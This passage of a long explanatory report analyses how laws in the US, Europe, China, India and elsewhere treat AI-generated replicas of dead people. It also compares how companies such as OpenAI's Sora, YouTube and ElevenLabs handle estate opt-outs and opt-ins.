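- An online service that had made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 for each work. It would reach that maximum after 150 displays.

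Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations that involved malice, fraud or knowledge of the illegality. Besides the right holder, a record company with an exclusive contract could sue over a replica of its artist.

Labelling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence. This would affect the makers of the hospital thumbnails of Parton, most of which already had labels. The rule makes more sense if the wrong lies in using someone's likeness without permission, which a label doesn't supply, than if it lies in deceiving the public. A label could still help indirectly, because the exception for documentary and historical works does not apply to a replica that gives a false impression of being authentic.

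The federal bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. AB 1836, which took effect the day before, would survive, as would the ELVIS Act. New York's 2021 statute would also survive, but its stricter rule on replicas in films and recordings might not, because it was added in December 2025.

### Who could be liable for a generated clip

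If a user prompts a company's model to produce the Diana confession and posts it on a video site run by someone else, the user, the developer and the site would be in quite different legal positions.

The user is the easiest party to hold liable. Under the federal bill, generating the clip and keeping it would not be a violation, because liability begins when someone makes a replica available to the public. The user would also have to know that the clip was an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoid finding out, which would be easy to prove against someone who had invented a confession. The widow who plays her husband's voice to their child at home would be safe because she isn't publishing anything and probably holds the right herself. Anonymous users are hard to find, but the bill would let a right holder obtain a subpoena requiring the site to identify them.

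The bill would strongly protect the developer of a general-purpose model, who would not be liable for what users publish just because the product can make replicas. The developer would lose that protection if the product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. An app sold as a Whitney Houston voice generator without her estate's consent would be at risk, but a video model that can also depict Houston would not be. Tennessee's provision on tools similarly depends on the product's "primary purpose or function". California's AB 1836 makes no such distinction. It applies to anyone who "produces" a replica, and a court would have to decide whether that means the person who writes the prompt, the company whose computers make the video, or both.

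The video site would be liable under the bill only if it failed to act on a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Its liability under existing state law is less clear. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited the exception to federal law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), while the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, included state law in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). The bill would classify the new federal right as intellectual property, so the exception would apply to it, but the disagreement over state claims would remain.

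A company can be both developer and host, as OpenAI was when it ran the Sora app. The bill treats material as uploaded by a user if the user directed the service to place it there, which probably covers someone who generates a clip and then shares it. If so, the company would have to respond to notices but would not be liable before it received one. A court might decide otherwise if the company itself chose the clip and used it in advertising.

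Courts have settled little of this law. The estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of an imitation comedy special in January 2024, partly under California's postmortem statute, but the parties settled that spring and the makers took the special down. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York let two living voice actors proceed with state-law claims against a company they accused of selling clones of their voices.

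No reported judgment seems to hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for depicting a dead person. It is also unsettled whether section 230 protects developers. The section covers information that somebody else provided, and a model's output is at least partly the developer's own work. A developer could reply that the user supplied the idea, the name and perhaps the photograph. That argument seems stronger for a clip that closely follows a detailed prompt than for one in which the model supplied the content of Diana's confession.

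## What rights survive death in other countries?

Much of the world does not treat a likeness as property that heirs inherit. Continental European countries protect it through personality rights, which cover a person's dignity, image, voice and name. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes these rights as traditionally defensive and not transferable, meaning that people can stop others from using their face but cannot sell the right to it outright. Courts in these countries have had to decide how a right so closely tied to one person can outlast that person. Pitcher and the followers of Epicurus disagreed over much the same problem.

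### Dignity that outlives the person

The actor Gustaf Gründgens ran a leading Berlin theatre under the Nazis. Klaus Mann, his former brother-in-law, based the main character of the novel *Mephisto* (1936) on him. The character is an actor who serves the regime to advance his career. Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from selling the book. The courts banned it, and the ban stood in 1971 because the Federal Constitutional Court split three to three.

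The court held that the right to develop one's personality ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it. But the first article of the German constitution obliges the state to protect human dignity, and this duty continues after death, so the law can still stop people from degrading the dead. The court added that the need for protection shrinks as the memory of the dead person fades. German judges agree with Pitcher that people can wrong the dead, but disagree with Scarre, who argues that the claims of the dead don't weaken with age.

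This protection has no fixed end date. In 1989, more than thirty years after the painter Emil Nolde died, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil disputes, protected him against forged signatures on pictures. Relatives who win such a case can have the depiction stopped, but they can't collect compensation for the injury to the dead person's dignity, because the court considers that money cannot give satisfaction to someone who has died.

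Commercial interests follow a different rule, which the Federal Court of Justice developed in a case about the film star Marlene Dietrich. After she died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her life licensed her name and picture for merchandise and a special edition of a car, and her daughter sued. In 1999 the court held that the commercial part of a personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages but must exercise the right in line with the dead person's known or presumed wishes. A second Dietrich case, decided the same day, involved a photocopier advertisement in which a lookalike re-enacted a scene from *The Blue Angel*. The court treated the lookalike's picture as an image of Dietrich herself, so an advertiser probably couldn't escape liability by arguing that a generated picture contains no real photograph.

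In 2006, the court limited the heirs' commercial right to ten years after death, the period for which a 1907 statute requires relatives' consent to publish a dead person's picture. The heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski had objected to people using the web address kinski-klaus.de to promote an exhibition about him. The judges reasoned that the public should eventually be free to engage with a famous person's life without paying the family. The ten-year limit did not apply to the protection of Kinski's dignity.

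If the shop's singer had been German, the heirs could demand a licence fee for the endorsement because the singer died only last month. Ten years after the death, they could object only if the advertisement degraded the singer or seriously distorted what the singer had stood for. Under German law, a racially demeaning clip of someone like King would violate that person's dignity whether or not anybody made money from it. The Georgia court took nearly the opposite approach to the busts of King, defining the wrong by the seller's financial gain.

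### The relatives' own injury

Article 9 of the French Civil Code protects privacy, and the courts developed a right to one's image from it. Both rights end at death. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in 1999 that only the person concerned can sue for a breach of privacy, so nobody inherits the claim. Relatives can still sue if they show harm to their own private life, or personal distress caused by an attack on the dead person's memory or on the respect due to that person.

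In February 1998 a gunman killed Claude Érignac, the French state's chief representative in Corsica. *Paris Match* printed a photograph of his body less than two weeks later. His widow and children sued, and the French courts ordered the magazine to publish a statement that it had used the picture without their consent. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, accepted that order in *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007), giving weight to the family's recent and violent loss.

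French defamation law works in a similar way. Under a press law of 1881, someone who defames the dead is liable only if they intended to damage the honour of living heirs or a surviving spouse. If this law applied to a fabricated confession by Princess Diana, the confession might be actionable if its maker intended to damage her sons' honour, but not if the maker only wanted to attract viewers.

French courts have disagreed about whether heirs can charge for the use of a dead person's image in advertising. In a 1988 case about the film actor Raimu, a court in Aix-en-Provence held that heirs inherit the commercial side of the right to an image. The Cour de cassation took the opposite view in 2018, saying that the right ends at death and does not pass to heirs, so heirs who want a fee can no longer rely on the Raimu decision.

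A claim based on the relatives' own injury fits Stella Parton's complaint better than American law does, because it treats grief itself as an injury. It would also let the widow sue a stranger who misused her husband's voice, even if the voice had no commercial value. Its weakness is that it depends on there being living relatives who are upset, so nobody could sue over a demeaning clip of someone who left no family.

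The passage of time also matters, as the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Plon v. France* (2004). Former French president François Mitterrand died on 8 January 1996. Nine days later, the publisher Plon released *Le Grand Secret*, in which his former doctor, Claude Gubler, revealed that Mitterrand had been diagnosed with cancer soon after taking office in 1981 and had hidden it from the public. Mitterrand's widow and children obtained a temporary ban on the book the next day, and a court made it permanent that October.

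The European judges accepted the temporary ban because the family was newly bereaved and the doctor had broken medical confidentiality. But they found that the permanent ban violated freedom of expression. By October the book had sold about 40,000 copies, its contents were online, and the public's interest in the history of Mitterrand's presidency had grown relative to the family's claim. *Plon* concerned true information that a doctor had a duty to keep secret, so it isn't a precedent for invented scenes, but it does support treating the weeks after a death differently from later years.

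The same court has been unsympathetic to relatives who object to criticism of powerful people. Stalin's grandson, Yevgeny Dzhugashvili, complained that Russian courts had failed to protect his grandfather's reputation against a newspaper that blamed Stalin for mass killings. The court rejected his complaint in 2014, noting that such historical figures inevitably remain open to public scrutiny and criticism. It would probably also reject a complaint from a dictator's daughter who wanted to suppress a film about his crimes.

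### Statutes that name who may sue

China and Spain avoid some of the uncertainty by specifying by law who can act for the dead. Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets the spouse, children and parents sue when someone harms a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If there is no spouse or child and the parents have died, other close relatives can sue. The parents of Qiao Renliang, the singer whose fans made an avatar of him, are therefore among the relatives the article covers.

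Article 994 has no fixed term, but the protection effectively ends when the last close relative dies. The article also doesn't define harm. Another article of the Code forbids forging someone's likeness by technical means, even without a commercial purpose. Courts could read the two articles together and treat any unauthorised replica as harmful, including one made out of affection.

China has special rules to protect people whom the state recognises as heroes and martyrs. If their relatives don't sue, prosecutors can sue in the public interest. Insulting them is also a crime, and in 2021 a court in Nanjing sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison over posts about soldiers who had died in a border clash with India. The case illustrates the risk that a government with the power to defend the dignity of the dead will use it to protect its own version of events.

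Chinese regulators have also made rules for the companies that supply the technology. Since January 2023, providers of tools that edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to obtain the depicted person's separate consent, a rule that is hard to apply when that person is dead. Since September 2025, regulators have required AI-generated content to carry a visible label in many settings and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that would have banned companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The draft went further than most Western proposals because the ban would have applied even when an elderly widow asked to hear her husband.

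Spain is unusual in letting people choose who will defend their honour, privacy and image after they die, and in providing for those who die without family. Under a 1982 law, people can name a person or organisation in their will to do this. If they named nobody, the spouse, descendants, parents and siblings who were alive at the time of the death can sue. If none of them remains, the public prosecutor can act until eighty years after the death. The law expressly treats using someone's name, voice or image in advertising as an infringement, whether or not the use is degrading.

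### Little or no right

The United Kingdom recognises neither a general personality right nor a specific right to one's own image, as Verfassungsblog notes. Living celebrities have to rely on other claims, the most useful of which is passing off. It stops traders from misleading customers into thinking someone has endorsed a product. The singer Rihanna won such a case over T-shirts sold by the retailer Topshop. An estate could try the same claim, but it would have to show that it still has goodwill, meaning a business reputation that attracts customers, and that the public was misled. Defamation claims end at death, so Diana's family can't sue over lies about her unless the lies also defame them.

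The best-known British dispute concerns Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in *Star Wars* (1977) and died in 1994. For *Rogue One* (2016), Lucasfilm filmed the actor Guy Henry and replaced his face with a computer-generated version of Cushing's. A related company paid Cushing's estate about £28,000. Tyburn Film Productions then sued, relying on a 1993 agreement in which Cushing had promised not to let anyone recreate him with special effects without Tyburn's consent.

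Tyburn sued the film companies for unjust enrichment, claiming that they had gained at its expense without a good legal reason. In September 2024 a High Court judge refused to dismiss the claim before trial, and the companies appealed. Tyburn could not argue simply that somebody owned Cushing's likeness after he died. It had to base its claim on a contract he had signed, which made its case against Lucasfilm difficult from the outset because a contract normally binds only the people who made it.

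Britain's advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, requires advertisers to take particular care with references to the dead so as not to cause offence or distress. The authority can tell an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement that breaks the code, but it can't award money to the family.

On 30 November 2026 the actors' union Equity published an open letter asking the UK government to introduce "personality rights" against unauthorised AI deepfakes. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) lists Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen among the other signatories. The letter has no legal effect, and Parliament would have to decide separately whether a right designed for working actors should continue after their deaths.

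Indian courts readily protect living celebrities but have mostly refused to extend that protection to heirs. Jayaram Jayalalithaa, a film star who became chief minister of Tamil Nadu, died in 2016. Her niece tried to stop a film and a web series based on Jayalalithaa's life, but the Madras High Court ruled against her in 2021, reasoning that a person's reputation and right to privacy end at death and cannot be inherited like property.

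After the actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in 2020, his father brought a similar case against a film apparently inspired by his son's life and death. In 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to block the film while the case continued, holding that the actor's rights to privacy, publicity and personality had died with him. Both disputes were about dramas performed by living actors and drawn largely from information that was already public. A judge might be less willing to allow a replica that puts new words in Rajput's mouth, but the reasoning in these decisions gives his family little basis for objecting as heirs to his rights.

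Indian criminal law is closer to the French approach. Accusing a dead person of something that would have harmed their reputation in life can be defamation if the accuser intends to hurt the family's feelings. That could cover a clip made to taunt Rajput's father, but not an advertisement.

### New rights against digital imitations

Cyprus has no general personality or image right, but in March 2026 its parliament amended copyright law to restrict deepfakes. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes Cyprus as the first EU member state to legislate against deepfakes through copyright. One new section forbids making a deepfake imitation of a performer's performance publicly available without express consent. Another extends this protection to everyone's physical characteristics, including voice and characteristic behaviour, for fifty years after death.

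Under the Cypriot law, victims can seek damages and court orders, and offenders risk criminal penalties. But legislators passed it without public consultation or parliamentary debate, and it has a clear gap in how it treats the dead. It requires express consent for a depiction but doesn't specify whether the right can be licensed or transferred. Wolters Kluwer thinks licensing is probably possible, and warns that an estate might then approve uses the dead person never authorised.

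Cyprus copied most of its law from a Danish proposal that Denmark has been slow to adopt. Danish political parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. Teilmann-Lock's *Copyright extension* (2025) gave 31 March 2026 as the planned start. The government then postponed it to 1 July and missed that date too. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that she hoped it would take effect at the new year. Parliament had apparently not passed it by early December.

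Under the earlier version that Denmark sent to the European Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, nobody could make a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent until fifty years after the year of death. Foreigners would have the same protection as Danes. The draft makes an exception for satire and criticism, which the October bill retains, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

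Like the proposed American federal right, the Danish one would apply only when someone shares a replica, so the widow could generate her husband's voice at home. A realistic clip of Diana would need consent until the end of 2047, assuming the law covers people who died before it took effect. The demeaning clip of King would not need consent, because he died in 1968 and the fifty-year term ended in 2018. A fixed term works tolerably well for licensing but poorly for preventing contempt, since the King clip insults people who are alive today.

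Performers would have stronger protection than other people. The draft allows compensation for imitations of a performance and applies the Copyright Act's inheritance rules to them. For everyone else, it appears to allow only removal and similar orders under that Act, and it doesn't specify who can consent after the person dies. If the final law leaves this open, a studio might find nobody able to give valid permission for a respectful film about an ordinary Dane who died last year.

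The main purpose of the Danish ban is to make content easier to remove. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a person who reports a post to a platform has to explain why it is illegal, and a specific ban would make that simple. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Karttunen points out that large platforms would have to block such content only within Denmark. She also reports that some experts think the new right would add little because existing laws already cover much of the harm.

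Those existing laws protect the dead more than British law does. In Denmark, defaming someone who died within the last twenty years can be a crime, and the time limit doesn't apply to the most serious accusations. Publishing private pictures of a dead person without justification is also an offence. If Diana had been Danish, the invented confession could well be defamatory under these rules, but because she died twenty-nine years ago, it would have to count as one of the most serious accusations.

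In Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz calls this approach the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Intellectual property exists so that people can trade in it, and he fears that companies will see a ban on unlicensed deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity". The objection seems particularly strong after death, when the person can no longer refuse a deal and the heirs receive the money. Verfassungsblog is more favourable, provided that strong dignity rights limit what a licence can permit. It argues that voices and faces already have a market and that performers need economic rights to take part in it.

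### Two gaps in European Union law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the data of the dead. Living people can use it against deepfakes because a realistic clip of an identifiable person almost always involves their personal data. They can object, ask for the data to be erased and claim compensation for proven damage. Member states can make their own rules for the dead, and these vary widely. Denmark applies the regulation for ten years after death, while France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data. Where a country has no such rule, only living people who also appear in the clip or are identifiable from it, such as Diana's sons, have a data protection claim.

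The second gap is in the EU's AI Act, which defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. "Existing persons" can mean either living people, which would exclude a fake of Diana, or real people as opposed to invented ones, which would include it.

The broad reading seems better. The word "existing" also applies to events, and an event is usually over by the time someone fakes footage of it. The German version of the Act uses a word meaning "real", and the English translation of the Danish draft's notes similarly refers to "actual persons". All the official language versions have equal authority, and when they differ, EU judges look to the law's purpose. This law is meant to prevent deception, and viewers can be deceived about the dead as easily as about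 the living. The narrow reading does fit ordinary English usage, however, and breaking the labelling rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is a reason not to stretch the words.

Cyprus's legislators also seem to have assumed the broad reading, under which a depiction of a dead person can be a deepfake. Their law borrows the AI Act's definition and protects people for fifty years after death, which would achieve little under a narrower reading. The Court of Justice, which has the final word, has not yet decided the question. Excluding dead people from the definition may also matter less than it first appears, because the definition covers places too. A realistic fake of Diana confessing in Kensington Palace resembles an existing place, even if she does not count as an existing person.

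The labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, whether or not it is a deepfake, so this duty would cover both the teacher's Lincoln and the vampire Thatcher. Those who use a system to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. In June 2026 the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice with technical details.

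The disclosure duty has a large exemption for people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A shop that makes an advertisement with the dead singer must label it, but a private user who posts the Diana clip for amusement might not have to. Labelling also doesn't replace consent, so the shop could comply with the AI Act and still lose a case brought by the singer's heirs in Germany.

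### One advertisement under eight legal systems

Suppose an advertiser wants a realistic video in which an actor who died twenty years ago praises a brand of coffee. The actor lived in the country concerned, and the actor's surviving spouse and children have not agreed to the video. The video is flattering and contains no old film footage, which might have its own copyright. If the broad reading of "existing persons" is right, the advertiser should also label the video as artificial in the five EU countries in the table.

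| Country | What the family could rely on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The actor's lasting dignity; the heirs' commercial right ended after ten years | Allowed, unless the video degrades the actor or seriously distorts what they stood for |
| France | Their own injury, such as distress at an attack on the actor's memory | Probably allowed, since the image right ended at death and the video is flattering |
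| Spain | The 1982 law, which relatives who were alive at the death can enforce | Needs permission |
| United Kingdom | Passing off, if the estate still has goodwill and customers are misled; a complaint under the advertising code | Usually allowed |
| Cyprus | The new right against deepfakes, for fifty years after death | Banned without express consent, though it is unclear who can give it |
| Denmark | At present, mainly the rules on good marketing practice; under the draft law, a fifty-year right | Uncertain now; would need consent if the law passes as drafted |
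| China | Article 994 of the Civil Code | Probably needs the family's permission |
| India | Very little, because courts have held that publicity and privacy rights end at death | Probably allowed, unless it misleads consumers about an endorsement |

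## How do estate opt-outs work, and whom do they leave unprotected?

An opt-out lets a company's model depict someone until a person entitled to object does so, while an opt-in requires consent first from a person entitled to give it. In 2025, OpenAI ended up using an opt-in for living people and an opt-out for dead people in its Sora video app.

### How Sora came to treat the dead differently

OpenAI designed its early image models, the DALL·E series, to block every picture of a public figure. It dropped that policy in March 2025, when it released a new image generator in ChatGPT. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, quotes the new rule, which allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI's stated reason was that such pictures could be useful in education, history, satire and politics. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head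 of model behaviour, writing as reservoirsamples, explained that staff did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect and preferred to let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves. That works for a living politician who dislikes the pictures, but it leaves open who should decide for someone who has died, such as Abraham Lincoln.

OpenAI was stricter when it launched Sora 2 and the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised measures to block public figures, except those who had added their own likeness to the app. Neither that document nor the model's system card mentioned the dead. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, OpenAI banned videos of living public figures from the start but initially permitted videos of dead ones.

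Some of the videos were merely silly. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes videos of Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets and of the children's television presenter Fred Rogers welcoming the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were much worse. The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions* reports fake footage of him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025) describes a clip in which he makes monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

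Families complained within days. Zelda Williams called the videos of her father, Robin Williams, "horrible, TikTok slop" and said they were not what he would have wanted. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) also reports that George Carlin's daughter Kelly was getting daily emails about videos of him and found fighting the videos "overwhelming, and depressing".

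OpenAI replied on 8 October that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It added that the estate or representatives of a "recently deceased" public figure could ask it to block the person's likeness. It did not tell Axios what "recently" meant. A ten-year limit, the period German courts apply to heirs' commercial rights, would have excluded the estates of King (died 1968), Carlin (2008), Jackson (2009) and Williams (2014).

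On 16 October OpenAI nevertheless paused all videos of King at his estate's request. In a joint statement with the estate, the company again mentioned free speech, but said that famous people and their relatives should have the final say over depictions of them. The statement no longer included the word "recently". King's daughter Bernice rejected the free speech argument for many of the videos, writing, "They were foolishness." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a public or historical figure, or whether each family would have to ask separately. Apparently each family did, because TheWrap reported in *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* that videos of Jackson and the television painter Bob Ross were still on the app after the King videos came down.

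Living performers gained stronger protection a few days later. After Sora produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, OpenAI tightened its controls on using anyone's voice or likeness without express consent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports both this change and the rule for historical figures, whose representatives could still only ask for a block.

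By 23 March 2026, Sora users could also upload photographs of other people if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI again did not mention the dead. The widow who wants to hear her husband read a story could truthfully have declared this only if he had agreed before he died.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. None of the reports attributes the closure to the dispute over depicting dead people. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, and that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the videos cost $15 million a day to make.

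### From an objection to a block

OpenAI seems never to have published a detailed opt-out procedure for Sora. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* cites an anonymous Hollywood agency executive who said that no formal process existed and that attempts to opt out had been "slow and cumbersome". YouTube hosts videos from many generators and has published much fuller rules, so it is a better guide to what a working scheme involves.

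Anyone who objects must first show standing, meaning a right to act for the dead person. An estate can send a will, a licensing contract or the court papers that confirm who administers it. OpenAI accepted requests from "authorized representatives" and estate owners, which suits King's estate better than a family that has never needed a lawyer. YouTube accepts privacy complaints about a dead person from close family members, whether or not they own any rights. Stella Parton could therefore probably complain about a fake video of her sister Dolly, even if she inherited no share of the rights that Tennessee law protects. But such a loose test also lets one relative object to a video that the rest of the family likes.

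The company then has to work out whom to block. A list containing only "Martin Luther King Jr." will miss "MLK", misspellings, and a description of a preacher speaking at the Lincoln Memorial in 1963, while one containing "Martin Luther King" will also block his father, who had the same name. Matching faces is no easier, because people's appearances change. Michael Jackson looked very different in 1972 and 2002, so his estate would have to supply pictures from several periods. The system would also have to distinguish King from David Oyelowo, who played him in the film *Selma* (2014).

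YouTube's likeness detection tool scans new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled. YouTube opened it to celebrities and their agents in April 2026 (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026), and Android Authority has since reported that nearly every adult user will get access. Under the tool's published terms, however, no one can be enrolled after death, because enrolling requires a government identity document and a short video of the person's own face. If someone enrols and then dies, the tool will eventually stop scanning for their face, because YouTube stores the data for no more than three years after they last signed in.

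Once a system can recognise the person, it can check the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows why it helps to check more than the prompt. When OpenAI tried to provoke the model into breaking its rules, the model produced 685 forbidden images in standard mode. The prompt classifiers would have caught 77.2% of them, the image checks 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The test covered OpenAI's image policies in general, so the results don't measure how well the system would enforce an opt-out, but they suggest that a block based on a name alone would miss quite a lot that a block based on both name and face would catch.

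None of this affects clips that already exist. OpenAI could delete videos from its own app and use its search tools to tell whether a clip found elsewhere came from Sora, but it could not remove copies from other companies' sites. The estate has to ask each site separately to remove its copies, whether or not a statute requires the site to respond.

Rich estates can pay a company to find depictions and request their removal, while families without such a service have to search by hand. According to TheWrap's *Inside the AI Ground War Against Celebrity Deepfakes*, a company called Loti may send as many as 1,000 takedown requests in a day for one famous client. Its customers include managers of dead celebrities' estates. One is CMG Worldwide, the licensing agent in the litigation over Marilyn Monroe T-shirts, according to Loti AI's *Loti Selected by CMG Worldwide to Protect Digital Likeness*.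 About half of Loti's clients reportedly don't mind harmless fan videos, so even people who can afford to remove everything often choose not to.

The last requirement is a way to appeal for estates whose requests fail and users whose depictions are removed. YouTube may give the uploader time to edit the video. If the uploader does not fix the problem, the company considers whether the video is realistic, whether it is labeled, and whether it is parody, satire, or otherwise in the public interest. It also considers whether the video shows a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product. An estate can lose under these criteria, and YouTube makes the final decision.

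Sora users could respond when OpenAI took action against them, but the company does not seem to have offered any way to challenge an estate's block. OpenAI's pause on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. would also have stopped a teacher from recreating his most famous speech for a history class. King's estate probably gained more from OpenAI than it would have from a court, since American statutes usually exempt satire and documentary.

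### Asking the estate first

ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech, runs an opt-in scheme for famous voices. Its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* lists Judy Garland, Maya Angelou, Laurence Olivier and the physicist Richard Feynman among the dead people whose voices customers can request. The customer describes the project, and if the rights holder approves it, the two sides sign a licence that should specify the permitted uses, countries and dates.

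Estates can also limit what a licensed voice will read. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* reports that ElevenLabs' reading app will not read swearing or sexual text in Garland's voice. Her daughter Liza Minnelli, who represented the estate, welcomed the project.

The shop that wants an endorsement from a singer who died last month could reasonably be asked to go through a process like this. An advertiser can wait, even though ElevenLabs warns that some approvals take several weeks.

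Even so, the consent comes from heirs or licensing companies. The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* notes that Caine is alive to give permission for his voice, unlike J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and whose voice is also in the catalogue. Nobody knows whether Oppenheimer would have agreed to narrate advertisements. The catalogue also includes Thomas Edison, who died in 1931. The proposed US federal right would end at most seventy years after death, so a private opt-in can last longer than the law would require.

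ElevenLabs can ask for permission first because it offers only a few dozen voices. A general-purpose image model can depict many thousands of dead people, and for most of them there is nobody to ask.

### Who should have to act first?

Families, talent agencies and their lawyers argue that companies should have to get consent, rather than estates having to opt out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls OpenAI's choice of an opt-out "deeply flawed" because it requires bereaved people to act to prevent abuse. The firm has an interest in the matter because it represents such families, but Kelly Carlin's experience supports its complaint. Rosenberg also objects that estates have to search the internet for misuse. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, doubts that rights holders could ever find every use.

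The opt-out also gives companies an incentive to wait for complaints. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that there may be "little legal downside" to waiting, because the law varies between states and may not cover deepfakes. A company that waits gets the publicity from popular videos, while families have to find the bad ones. OpenAI itself objected when others proposed opt-outs for AI training data, warning of "significant implementation challenges", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

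Defenders of the opt-out reply that an opt-in would give heirs control over how history is depicted. OpenAI's head of model behaviour argues that companies easily imagine the harm a picture might do but rarely count the jokes, lessons and ideas that a restriction prevents. The argument is particularly strong for dead people. Most have no representative who could consent, so requiring consent would amount to a ban on depicting them.

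Heirs with a veto affect how people tell history. The makers of *Selma* had to write substitutes for King's speeches because his estate had licensed the originals to another studio. Copyright caused that problem, but an opt-in rule for likenesses would give heirs similar power over any AI-made film about him.

Companies that grant vetoes to sympathetic families may also find it hard to refuse powerful people, because a company that blocks depictions whenever someone with standing asks has no principled reason to refuse the next person. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* raises the concern that political pressure could leave half of all image generators mocking only Democrats and the other half refusing to show real people at all. This is speculation, and it mainly concerns living politicians.

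The two sides tend to have different depictions in mind. The agencies are thinking of fake performances and endorsements that someone would otherwise have paid for, while the defenders are thinking of a cartoon or a history lesson. A company could require consent for advertisements but not for cartoons, and ElevenLabs' customers already accept a similar rule for commercial work. The two sides still disagree about the many realistic videos that people make for fun, which fall between these cases.

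### Five schemes and four difficult cases

A company could choose from at least three other schemes. It could refuse realistic depictions of everyone who died within a fixed period, such as the past ten years, without waiting for anyone to apply. It could join other companies in a shared registry, so that an estate would record its objections once and every member would follow them. Or it could follow instructions that people leave while they are alive. These schemes can be combined, but their weaknesses are easier to see one at a time.

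| Scheme | Rival heirs | A person with no estate | An estate that wants to silence criticism | A dictator's family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The heir who objects wins | No protection, because nobody objects | The estate can block its critics | The family can block films about his crimes |
| Opt-in | The heir who consents wins, unless all must agree | A total ban, because nobody can consent | Critics need the estate's permission | Only portraits the family likes get made |
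| Fixed period | Their quarrel makes no difference | Full protection, but only for the period | Critics must wait for the period to end | Victims must wait too |
| Shared registry | The conflict is visible, but somebody still has to settle it | No protection unless a public body can register them | One entry blocks critics on every member's model | One entry blocks his victims everywhere |
| Instructions left in life | The dead person's choice overrides both | Protection only for those who left instructions | The estate cannot add restrictions of its own | The dictator can forbid criticism himself |

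Suppose a dead singer has two children, one of whom wants to license a new duet while the other finds the idea repellent. A scheme that lets either child opt out will block the duet, and one that lets either opt in will allow it, whatever the merits of their arguments. A company could defer to whoever legally holds the rights, but in India there may be no such person, because courts there have held that publicity rights end at death.

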